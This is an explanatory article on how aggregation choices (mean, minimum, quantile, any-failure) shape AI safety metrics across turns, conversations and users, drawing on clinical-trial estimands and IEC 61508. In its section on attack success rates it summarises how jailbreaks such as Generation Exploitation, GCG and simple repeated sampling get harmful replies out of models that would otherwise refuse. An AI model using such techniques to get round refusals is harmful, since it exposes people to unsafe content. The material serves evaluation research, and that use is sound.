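# Choosing Aggregation Functions for AI Safety Metrics Across Turns, Episodes and Users

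## What an aggregation function does to safety results

An aggregation function is a rule that turns many scores into one. In AI safety evaluation, a judge (a person or another AI model) usually reads one chatbot reply or the record of an agent's work and marks it as a failure or not. A large evaluation produces thousands of these marks, and the people who decide whether to release, buy or restrict a system rarely read them one by one. They act on a few summary numbers, which depend on the aggregation function as well as on the system's behaviour.

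Evaluators often use their software's default aggregation rule. Inspect, a toolkit for running AI evaluations, averages repeated runs of a task unless the user picks another rule, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics*. Another toolkit, lm-evaluation-harness, keeps only the first run's score by default, according to its *Scoring and Metrics*. Suppose an agent attempts one task five times and deletes a file it had no permission to touch, but only on the fourth attempt. Its failure rate is 20% under Inspect's default and 0% under lm-evaluation-harness's. An evaluator who wants to know whether the agent ever deletes the file needs a third rule, which counts the task as failed if any attempt fails.

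### Turns, episodes and users

Safety data can be grouped at three levels. The smallest is the turn, which is one user message and the system's reply to it. Turns make up an episode, which is one complete conversation or agent run. Episodes are then grouped by user, since most people use the system more than once.

Laboratory tests add a layer of repetition, because the same model can behave differently each time it is given the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks five times. Tasks can also be grouped into higher layers. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, describes repeats within test questions, questions within subdomains and subdomains within domains.

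An evaluator who wants one number has to combine scores across all of these layers, and can use a different function at each. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for scoring multi-turn conversations, combines the scores within each turn, then the turns within each conversation, then the conversations within the dataset. Its main results use the mean within turns, the minimum across turns and the mean across conversations, so the dataset's average score is the average of each conversation's lowest turn score.

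The layers also affect how much the data can show. Ten failures from one user are weaker evidence about users in general than ten failures from ten users, because results from the same person or the same prompt resemble one another, which statisticians call clustering. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper, compared methods that model the layers with methods that ignore them, and reported that ignoring them biased the estimates enough that two models could look different when they were not.

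Averaging too early permanently loses information. For example, two users might each have ten conversations of ten turns. One user sees a single failing turn in every conversation, while the other has nine clean conversations and one in which every turn fails. Both have a turn failure rate of 10%. If the evaluator stores only that figure for each user, nobody can later work out how many conversations contained a failure. Similarly, Luettgau and colleagues argue that averaging over repeats removes the variation between them, which tends to make the conclusions overconfident.

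### Five aggregation functions

Most summaries of safety data rest on one of these functions or on a combination of them.

- Mean: add up the scores and divide by their number. For pass/fail data this gives the share of turns, episodes or users that failed.
- Minimum: keep only the worst safety score in the group. If a safe reply scores 1 and an unsafe reply scores 0, one unsafe reply brings the whole conversation to 0.
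- Quantile: line up the results in order and read off the value below which a stated share of them lies. The 95th percentile of users' failure rates is the rate that all but the worst-served 5% of users stay at or under.
- Time-weighted average: multiply each result by the length of time it covers before averaging. An unsafe state that lasts an hour then counts sixty times as much as one that lasts a minute.
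- Time to first failure: count the turns, or the minutes, from the start of an episode until something goes wrong. Many episodes end before anything does, and for those the evaluator knows only that the time is longer than the episode.

With pass/fail data, using the minimum amounts to reporting the any-failure rate, the share of episodes, tasks or users with at least one failure. The usual argument for it is that a system cannot take back harmful advice. *DailySafe* (2026), a test of assistants that work with both text and images, instructs its judge that a later correction does not cancel unsafe guidance given earlier in the conversation.

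Evaluators can also use several aggregation functions on the same conversations. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a paper on a training method for models that handle images, applies its pass mark to scores averaged over the turns of a dialogue. It also reports a survival probability, the estimated share of dialogues still free of failure after ten turns.

### Two systems with the same failure rate

An invented example shows how much the results of these functions can differ. Two systems each serve 100 users, with 10 conversations per user and 10 turns per conversation, for a total of 1,000 conversations and 10,000 turns per system. Each system fails on 100 turns.

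System A fails once for every user. System B fails on every turn of one user's ten conversations and never fails for anyone else.

| Summary | System A | System B | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn failure rate | 1% | 1% | Neither |
| Any-failure rate per conversation | 10% | 1% | B |
| Any-failure rate per user | 100% | 1% | B |
| Turn failure rate of the worst-off user | 1% | 100% | A |

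The mean over turns is the same for both systems. B looks ten times safer when we count the conversations that met a failure and a hundred times safer when we count the users who did, but A looks a hundred times safer when we compare the worst-off users. The 95th percentile of users' turn failure rates is 1% for A and 0% for B, so B appears flawless by that measure because its one badly served user is beyond the cut-off. A tail average, which is the mean of everything past such a cut-off, would include that user. Weighting turns by time changes nothing if they all last equally long. Time to first failure is one turn in each of B's ten bad conversations, while for A it depends on where in the conversation each failure falls, which the example does not specify.

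These figures are all correct, but they measure different things, and which one matters depends on how the harm works. If each failure is dangerous by itself, such as recommending a lethal dose of a medicine, A has put 100 people at risk and B has put one person at risk many times. If a single failure is only a nuisance and the damage comes from repetition, as when a chatbot agrees day after day with a user's delusion, A has done almost no harm and B has seriously harmed one person. B may also be unfair in a way that A is not, if its one user represents everyone who writes in a particular language.

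The arithmetic behind the reversal is short. When all conversations have the same number of turns,

turn failure rate = any-failure rate per conversation × average share of failing turns in the conversations that fail.

For A this is 10% × 10%, and for B it is 1% × 100%, so both products are 1%. With users in place of conversations, the products are 100% × 1% for A and 1% × 100% for B, which are also both 1%. A mean over turns gives only the product, so A and B get the same score even though their factors differ.

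A turn failure rate therefore sets only loose limits on the any-failure rate. If the turn rate is p and each group contains n turns, the any-failure rate lies between p and n × p, capped at 100%. With p at 1%, between 1% and 10% of conversations and between 1% and 100% of users have a failure. A is at the top of both ranges and B is at the bottom. A system whose turns failed independently would have failures in about 9.6% of conversations and for 63% of users, closer to A than to B. Real failures tend to cluster, so an evaluator can't safely calculate the number of affected users from the turn rate and has to count them.

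### How often the choice matters in practice

A and B are extreme by design, and published results are milder. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) reports one clear reversal, from tests of eight language models on 500 scripted medical conversations of three turns each. In every script, the user describes a serious illness, says they plan to treat it without a doctor and asks which medicine to take, then follows up twice. Of the 12,000 replies, 47.5% were unsafe, and 71.6% of the 4,000 conversations contained at least one unsafe reply.

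Two of the eight models swap places between those measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro was safer than Llama 4 Maverick by the mean, with unsafe replies on 67.8% of turns against 73.9%, but less safe by the any-failure rate, with at least one unsafe reply in 97.2% of conversations against 90.6%. As in A and B, the order changes because Llama's unsafe replies were concentrated in fewer conversations, with about 2.4 in each conversation that had any, compared with about 2.1 for Gemini.

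However, this is the only one of the 28 possible pairs of models whose order reverses between the two measures. An automated judge labelled the conversations. On the 400 that two physicians also labelled, its any-failure rate was 4.5 points too low, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

*UniDial-EvalKit* also supports this, with data on whether models follow instructions over several turns. Higher scores are better. Model rankings stayed fairly stable across aggregation rules, but scores varied widely. GLM-5 scored 52.6% with means within and across turns, and 7.1% with minimums at both steps. GPT-5.4's score ranged from 55.4% with minimums to 100% with maximums.

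The choice of aggregation function may therefore matter little to an evaluator who only wants to rank a handful of models, at least when the models differ a good deal. It does matter when the evaluator compares a score with a fixed limit. Under a rule such as "release the system if it scores above 50%", the same GLM-5 model would pass with one function and fail badly with the other.

An average can also hide rare cases, even when there is no reversal to reveal the problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a diagnostic test set in which only 2 of 60 cases were high-risk. An agent that handled both of those wrongly and all the others correctly would still be right in 96.7% of cases, so the paper reports the high-risk group separately. Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score for each agent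 but leave out safety, arguing that safety violations are "a tail phenomenon" and that an agent that behaves well 99% of the time may do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging AI advice in industrial settings, keeps a set of scores alongside the aggregate because two systems with equal totals can fail in different ways.

### Very large numbers of users

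Small rates matter more as the number of users grows. ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. At that scale, a failure that affects one user in a million each week affects 1,200 people. A test with 100 users, the size used for A and B, would almost certainly miss it. Use is also uneven. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If the failure rate per message stays the same, established users encounter more failures a day than new ones, and an average over messages does not show this difference.

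Two older fields have worked on parts of this problem. Reliability engineering studies rare failures over long use. It measures failures per hour of operation or per demand on the system, and sets targets in the same units. For example, Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, adapted one of the field's stress-testing methods to language models by sending each of about 225 prompts up to 100 times. Four models that looked alike after three or fewer samples per prompt had substantially different failure rates when sampled more.

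Before a clinical trial begins, its investigators write down which harms they will count, over what period, and whether they will compare the number of patients harmed or the number of harmful events. Statisticians call the quantity defined by these choices the estimand, or target quantity. The example above shows why investigators define it in advance. Once the results are in, the developer of System A can point to the worst-off user and the developer of System B to the share of users affected, and each can truthfully say that their own system is a hundred times safer.

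## Define the failure, the unit and the exposure

Before choosing a formula, an evaluator has to define the target quantity by deciding what counts as a failure, which unit to count (turns, episodes or users), how much use the count covers and which inputs the system receives during that use. For example, a mean over conversations depends on whether refusals count as failures.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives a worked example for a customer-support assistant that answers billing questions and cannot change accounts. The company would accept a particular version only if it could be 95% confident that the probability of a serious failure in a billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%, for a stated population of customers and a stated period. Serious failures might include materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account details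 or a false report that the dispute is settled. A conversation starts with a new dispute and ends with an adequate answer, a handover to a person, the customer giving up or a preset limit on its length. The 2.5% is illustrative, but if the other parts are missing, two assessors can measure different things and both call the result the failure rate.

Reliability engineers call the mix of requests that a system meets in use its operational profile. It enters the calculation as a set of weights:

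failure probability = sum over all kinds of request of (share of use × probability of failure on that kind).

Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another, or failure rates of 9.1% and 44.8%. If nine in ten real requests resembled the easier test and the rest resembled the harder one, the model's weighted failure rate would be 12.7%. If the proportions were reversed, the same model's rate would be 41.2%.

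Many safety tests deliberately over-represent difficult or dangerous requests to find faults. The number of faults is a poor guide to how often users will encounter one. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

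An evaluator can still estimate the failure rate in real use from a test full of hard cases, by weighting each kind of request by its share of that use. Suppose dangerous requests make up half of a test but 1% of real use, and the system fails on 20% of dangerous requests and 0.1% of ordinary ones. The raw failure rate is about 10%, and the reweighted rate is about 0.3%.

### The estimand framework from clinical trials

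Drug trials have a standard form for these decisions. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common technical rules for drug regulators and companies, finished E9(R1), an addendum to its statistical guideline. The US FDA's edition, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), advises investigators to choose the estimand, or target quantity, before the statistical method.

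Statisticians often read the addendum as giving an estimand five attributes, as *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (2025) does. One of them is the handling of intercurrent events. These are events after the start of treatment, such as a switch to another drug or a death, that change what later measurements mean or prevent them from existing. In *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) count only four attributes in the original text and regard the fifth as a later interpretation. The count matters little because investigators have to decide how to handle these events either way.

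| Attribute | In a drug trial | In an AI evaluation | Example: the billing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | The patients the result applies to | The users and the requests they bring | Customers who open a billing dispute, in the same mix as last quarter's records |
| Treatment | The drug, the dose and the alternative | The exact system, with its prompts, tools and filters, and the system to compare it with | Version 2 against version 1, both with the output filter and human handover switched on |
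| Variable | The outcome for each patient | The outcome for each turn, episode or user | Whether the customer receives at least one serious failure within 20 turns |
| Intercurrent events | Stopping the drug, switching, death | Refusals, departures, operator interventions, filter blocks | Keep following the conversation and count whatever reaches the customer |
| Population-level summary | For example, a difference in risk | The aggregation function across units | Share of conversations with a serious failure, version 2 minus version 1 |

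The example uses two aggregation functions. "At least one serious failure" applies the any-failure rule within a conversation, and the last row takes a mean across conversations. The variable includes the exposure, as a limit of 20 turns, because exposure has no row of its own. Without a limit, a version whose conversations run twice as long would have more chances to fail. The FDA text makes a similar point about trials, where differences in how long investigators observed each group can look like a treatment effect.

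*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies nearly the same list to trials that give people access to AI tools. It warns that waiting to define the target until after the data are collected makes false positives more likely.

### Refusals, departures, takeovers and blocks

Intercurrent events also occur in AI systems. The assistant may refuse to answer, the user may leave, a human operator may step in, or a safety filter may block a reply before the user sees it. E9(R1) describes five strategies for handling such events. An invented log of 1,000 billing conversations shows how much the choice of strategy matters.

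The customer and the assistant complete 750 conversations, 11 of which include a serious failure. The customer leaves another 100 early, 2 of them after a serious failure. In 60, the assistant refuses a legitimate question. In 50, a human agent takes over, and in one of these the agent, not the assistant, makes a serious mistake. In the remaining 40, the filter blocks a draft reply and ends the conversation, and 25 of the blocked drafts were seriously wrong.

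| E9(R1) strategy | What the evaluator counts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Everything the customer receives, whatever happens on the way | 1.4% (14 conversations) |
| While on treatment | Only what the assistant sends before the event | 1.3% (13) |
| Hypothetical | What customers would have received with no filter | 3.9% (39) |
| Composite variable | Serious failures by the assistant, plus every refusal, takeover and block | 16.3% (163) |
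| Principal stratum | Only conversations that would run to the end under both systems | Unknown from one system's log |

The assistant meets Zhao's illustrative limit under treatment policy. It failed in 14 of 1,000 independent conversations (1.4%), which gives an upper 95% confidence bound of about 2.2%. If the target is the assistant without its filter, the same log gives a rate of 3.9%, which is over the limit. A company deciding whether to launch the whole service needs the 1.4% figure, but a company that plans to license the assistant to clients who may not run the filter needs the 3.9% figure. A manager can use the composite figure to see how often the assistant fails to do its job, but it's a poor safety measure because a new version could improve it by refusing less, even while leaking more.

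The while-on-treatment figure can make a bad system look better than it is, because an assistant that drives customers away after two turns has little time to fail. The FDA text calls for particular care when the event is more common under one treatment than the other, and advises investigators to also report when the events happened.

Comparing only each system's completed conversations does not reliably estimate the principal stratum because, as the FDA text explains, the people who stay with one system may differ from those who stay with the other. Unlike doctors, AI evaluators can run the same scripted user against both systems, or against one system with the filter on and then off. This works well for filters and refusals but less well for departures, since a script only imitates a real customer's decision to leave.

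Analysts also need to distinguish departures from missing data. A customer giving up on the assistant is an intercurrent event. If a log stops because the study period ended, whatever would have followed is missing data under E9(R1), and the analyst handles it as censoring.

Hernán and colleagues object to E9(R1) beginning with a list of intercurrent events. They would begin with a full description of the treatment, because an evaluator needs it to judge whether an event departs from the treatment. A patient who stops a drug after serious side effects is still following a protocol that requires stopping in that case. Similarly, if the filter is part of the system under test, a block is the system working as designed, and the evaluator does not need a strategy for handling it. Their order seems more practical for AI evaluation, where the evaluator has to decide anyway whether the filter and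 the human agent belong to the system. Hernán and colleagues also regard the "while on treatment" strategy as an instruction for handling data, not a target quantity.

### Failures per demand and failures per hour

The unit of exposure also depends on how often a hazard arises. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns, uses one measure for systems that rarely have to act and another for systems that act often or continuously. Electropedia, the standards body's online dictionary, defines a low-demand system as one that has to act no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as engineers test it. Systems that exceed either limit are high-demand or continuous.

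Lundteigen and Rausand explain the reasoning in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*. A low-demand system can be broken for months without harming anyone, so engineers want the probability that it is broken when a demand comes. When a system is in constant use, any dangerous failure may lead directly to an accident, so engineers want to know how often it fails. The standard sets four safety integrity levels (SILs) on each scale, with level 4 the strictest (reproduced by the testing company Intertek, 2026).

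| Level | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

For a low-demand system, the frequency of hazardous events is the probability of failure on demand multiplied by the frequency of demands. Suppose a monitor must stop an AI agent from copying passwords out of a company's network, and a real attempt occurs once every two years. If the monitor misses 1 attempt in 1,000, the company can expect one leak in 2,000 years. A filter on a popular chatbot with the same miss rate that checks 1,000 harmful drafts an hour would let one through every hour. If each miss were dangerous, that rate would be 100,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1, which is one failure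 in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

Chatbot filters therefore resemble high-demand systems, while agent monitors and shutdown mechanisms resemble low-demand ones if the agents rarely misbehave. AI that steers a vehicle or runs industrial equipment is closest to continuous mode. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* lists machine speed control, furnace burners and fly-by-wire aircraft as examples of that mode. A general chatbot fits none of these modes well, because it isn't a safety device guarding some other machine. Lundteigen and Rausand question the once-a-year border and note that the low-demand measure also works for part of the high-demand range. An evaluator who is unsure which mode applies can report the failure probability per conversation and the number of conversations per week, which readers can multiply to get the expected number of failures per week.

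The levels are harder to borrow than the units. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, says that engineers cannot in general put a probability on failures caused by design faults, but it lets them claim a level if they meet all the standard's requirements. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that following the recommended techniques is not enough for machine learning, since a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The draft covers one class of AI software directly and another only with extra requirements from a companion document. Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and the 2010 edition is still the published one.

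### When two attack success rates are comparable

AI evaluators often compare attack success rates without settling these questions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, propose two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two target quantities are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, is that the reported rates accurately estimate those quantities. To define a target quantity, an evaluator has to specify what counts as a successful attack, which harmful goals the attackers have, what resources and information they can use, and how to combine repeated attempts.

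Their main example is a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of characters to add to the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the reported success rates were 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation had 392 tries per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising reply, while GCG had only one try. A request that succeeds on only 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392, so these figures cannot show which technique is stronger.

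Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 harmful requests, drawing 49 replies per request at each of 49 settings. The success rate of a single reply stayed around 20%, except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. Randomness made many requests less likely to succeed but raised others from almost no chance per reply to a small one, which becomes a large chance of at least one success over 49 tries. An evaluator would therefore rate most of the settings about equally safe when counting single replies, but would rate the more random ones far more dangerous when counting any success in 49.

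They also took 160 requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, without a jailbreak and with very random sampling. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but plain repetition would probably have outranked most of the jailbreaks.

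Even the same name can refer to different counting rules. In some papers "Top-1" means the share of requests that at least one attack breaks, and in another it means the success rate of the best attack template across all requests. If ten templates each break a different tenth of the requests, the rate is 100% by the first definition and 10% by the second.

Two rates can share a counting rule and still mislead because of the judge. The expected result is

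observed rate = true rate × share of successes the judge catches + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless replies it wrongly flags.

In an example from the paper, the true attack success rate is 50% for two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the observed rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of harmless replies for the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. The paper also cites a jailbreak study in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%.

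The requests may not be harmful either. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten "political activities" requests in the 17-jailbreak comparison against OpenAI's usage policy. They found that complying with one would clearly break the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found similar problems in the details of the set-up. They ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with small changes that any researcher might make, such as a different chat template. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and dropped to 47% without a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation). They also point out that the more tries an attack gets, the more likely the judge is to count a harmless reply as a success by mistake. If a judge wrongly flags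 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one in 392.

### Tracking one system over time

An engineer could reply that most of this matters little in daily work, where the aim is to check whether this month's version is better than last month's on the same test. Zhao counts such regression testing among the legitimate uses of benchmarks. Beyer and colleagues note, as a counterargument to their own position, that image generation advanced rapidly even though its standard metrics were biased and disagreed with human perception.

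The reply is right as long as the errors stay constant. Suppose a judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies. If the true success rate falls from 50% to 40%, the measured rate falls from 60% to 54%. The measured rates are too high and understate the improvement, but they move in the right direction. They can therefore be used to detect that a version has become worse, but not to show that any version is below a limit such as 2.5%.

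The judge's errors can change between versions. A new version may write longer or more hedged replies that the judge scores differently, so the 60% and 46% above could come from two versions of one system even if the true rate had not changed. Chouldechova and colleagues add that if a developer trains the new version on the test questions without the evaluators' knowledge, the same test no longer measures the same thing. They also note that two tests can be comparable without being identical. For example, an evaluator measuring toxic speech in Canada needs different procedures for English and French, but one definition of toxic speech for both.

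Some of the protection takes little work. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 replies by hand whenever a new attack or defence might confuse the judge, and an engineer can do the same for each major version of the system. Zhao recommends recording the version of the judge and its instructions separately from the version of the system, so that engineers don't mistake a change in one for a change in the other. Engineers should also keep the individual replies so that they can run a new judge on an old version's output. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the logged data from earlier studies were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

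## Combine the turns of one conversation

Once a judge has scored every reply in a conversation, the evaluator has to combine the scores into one result. The billing assistant's rule, "at least one serious failure within 20 turns", takes the minimum of pass/fail scores. Other common choices are the mean, the last turn's score and the average of the worst few turns. In the formulas below, a conversation has n turns with scores s₁ to sₙ, and higher scores mean safer replies.

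| Rule | Formula | Kind of harm it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n | Each poor reply adds a little harm, as when flattery feeds a delusion |
| Minimum | the lowest of s₁ to sₙ | One reply is enough, as with a lethal dose |
| Last turn | sₙ | Only the end result matters, as with the final draft of a contract |
| Worst-k average | sum of the k lowest scores / k | A few bad replies do the damage, as when a chatbot repeatedly misses signs of a crisis |

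Three invented conversations, each with ten turns scored from 1 to 10, show how much the rules' results can differ. In the first, the assistant gives one dangerous reply (1) halfway through and nine perfect ones (10). In the second, every reply is mediocre (6). In the third, the assistant gives seven perfect replies (10), then three poor ones (3).

| Rule | One dangerous reply | Mediocre throughout | Poor ending |
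|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.1 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| Minimum | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Last turn | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Worst-2 average | 5.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

Each rule ranks the conversations differently. The conversation with the dangerous reply ranks safest by the mean and by the last turn, but least safe by the minimum. If that reply recommended a lethal dose, the minimum is the only suitable rule of the four.

Even when harm builds up gradually, the mean leaves out how long the conversation lasted. A 40-turn conversation with the same mean as a 10-turn one contains four times as many poor replies, so an evaluator who uses the mean should also report the length.

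### Short failures in a long conversation

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) gives an example of a mean hiding a serious lapse. Keeman and Keeman ran each of three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini) five times through 14 scripted emotional conversations of ten turns each. An automated judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including crisis detection, which covers recognising signs of danger and responding appropriately.

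In one script, the user is a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm who is in acute distress. GPT-4o's mean crisis-detection score for the conversation was 6.76, but its score fell to 3.6 in turns 2 and 3, as the teenager disclosed the self-harm. Keeman and Keeman treat scores below 5 as a clinical concern, so the mean is above the threshold even though the model failed in the turns that mattered most. The 3.6 is also an average over five runs. GPT-4o failed to recognise the crisis in two of them, but an evaluator who saw only the average could not tell this from five equally weak runs.

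The mean ranked the models correctly but didn't show how badly GPT-4o had done. GPT-5-mini never dropped below 7.8 on this script, so its mean must also have been higher than GPT-4o's.

The scores come from a language model running on EmpathyC, a platform developed by the first author's company, and no human experts scored the replies for comparison. Five runs of one script are too few to estimate how often GPT-4o would miss such a crisis.

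A strict pass mark on the mean solves the problem only for short conversations. Suppose a conversation needs a mean of 9 to pass, and every reply scores 10 except for one that scores 1. The conversation fails with eight turns or fewer but passes with nine or more. *SaFeR-Steer*, which uses a pass mark of this kind, tried looser and stricter marks and found that its ranking of models held. This supports the ranking, but it does not show that the passing dialogues had no serious failures.

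The mean can also hide an improvement. If an engineer changes only some of the replies,

change in the mean = share of turns changed × average change in those turns.

Averaging over turns can hide a large improvement in a few of them. Raising one reply in 20 from a score of 1 to 10 raises the mean by only 0.45 points. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools in conversation, tested a step that rewrites only the turns flagged by an automated checker. Over 322 dialogues, the step raised the average quality score by 0.009, and all the versions tested scored between 0.858 and 0.871. The paper does not treat that margin as evidence that the step works, and instead measures the step's effect on the rewritten turns. An engineer testing a safety fix can likewise measure its effect on the turns it changes.

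### When the mean works well

The mean did better in a larger audit. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a language model played users with one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. One judge model scored each exchange by itself, and another scored each conversation as a whole. The mean of the exchange scores correlated with the whole-conversation score at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

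This result is compatible with Keeman and Keeman's. The 810 conversations ranged from almost entirely safe to harmful for most of their length, and a mean separates those extremes easily. The correlation shows that the mean sorts such conversations well, but it doesn't show that the mean would reveal two bad turns in an otherwise good conversation.

The conversations also developed differently. In Keeman and Keeman's scripts, the crisis resolves and the scores usually recover by the end, which raises the mean. In the audit, concerning behaviour tended to increase from turn to turn, and the simulated user could end the conversation once the chatbot had failed, so there were often few later safe replies to dilute the failure. When Weilnhammer and colleagues extended the shortened conversations to the full ten turns, the results hardly changed.

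They were also looking mostly for gradual harm. Their main concern was a chatbot whose replies seem supportive one at a time but together reinforce a user's delusion, avoidance or dependence. The mean is a reasonable score for that kind of harm, but a poor one for a single reply that fails to recognise that a teenager is suicidal.

### Scoring a conversation by its worst turn

Some benchmarks use the minimum instead. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 4,053 dialogues of 3 to 10 turns in Chinese and English. Each dialogue uses one of seven jailbreak techniques, such as role play or a false argument, to draw out an unsafe reply. A judge model scores every reply from 1 to 10, and the lowest score becomes the dialogue's score. Cao and colleagues argue that this matches human intuition, because one compromised reply can undermine a whole dialogue when its turns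 depend on one another.

*MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark of general conversational ability, also scored dialogues by their lowest turn. It made the same argument and gave a second reason. The benchmark gives the model a prepared conversation history at every turn instead of the model's own earlier replies. A model can copy the pattern of the good answers in that history, which inflates its later scores and therefore its mean.

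SafeDialBench also uses prepared histories, which weakens its argument for the minimum. If the tested model gives an unsafe reply at turn 3, the prepared history replaces that reply before turn 4, so the failure cannot affect the model's later replies. The turns are closer to separate tests than to a connected conversation. The minimum is still a sensible rule for SafeDialBench, but the reason is that a real user could act on the one unsafe reply.

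One bad reply seems to make the rest of a conversation modestly worse on average. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested this by replacing the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer version, then continuing the conversation from both versions. The chatbot's later replies were about 0.4 points less concerning on a ten-point scale after the safer version, and the difference was still detectable five turns later.

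The minimum also lowers scores a great deal, as the instruction-following results from *UniDial-EvalKit* on the Multi-IF benchmark showed. A turn in Multi-IF can contain several instructions, so evaluators choose between a mean and a minimum twice, first to combine the instructions in each turn and then to combine the turns.

| Model | Means at both steps | Mean within turns, minimum across turns | Minimums at both steps |
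|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 81.73% | 68.61% | 47.50% |
| GLM-5 | 52.63% | 25.88% | 7.13% |

The middle column shows the effect of changing only how turns are combined, which lowers Qwen3-Max's score by 13 points and GLM-5's by 27. The rest of the drop between the first and last columns comes from scoring each turn by the instruction that the model followed worst. Most quotations of this experiment would compare the first and last columns, which combines the two effects.

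The ranking of the models was mostly stable, with small exceptions. GPT-5.4 led Gemma 4 31B by half a point when the minimum was taken only across turns, but trailed it by 0.4 points when minimums were taken at both steps. The test measured compliance with formatting instructions, which models may break more often than safety rules and in a different pattern, so safety scores may not fall by the same amounts.

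A minimum can also give so many conversations the same low score that it no longer separates them. *Soda-Eval* (2024), a study of evaluating open-ended dialogue, found the minimum more representative of a dialogue's quality than the average, because a dialogue with a critical error can hardly be good. However, most of its dialogues then received a score of 2.

### Scoring only the first or the last turn

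A test that stops after one reply measures safety only at the first turn. The three-turn conversations from Jamil and Schmitt, in which seriously ill users ask how to treat themselves, show what such a test misses. The table gives the share of unsafe replies at the first turn, at the last turn and averaged over all three turns, followed by the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply.

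| Model | First turn | Last turn | Mean of three turns | Any turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 12.0% | 17.5% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 21.4% | 26.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 34.6% | 35.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 56.0% | 47.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 59.6% | 55.2% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 71.0% | 56.4% | 86.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 83.4% | 73.9% | 90.6% |
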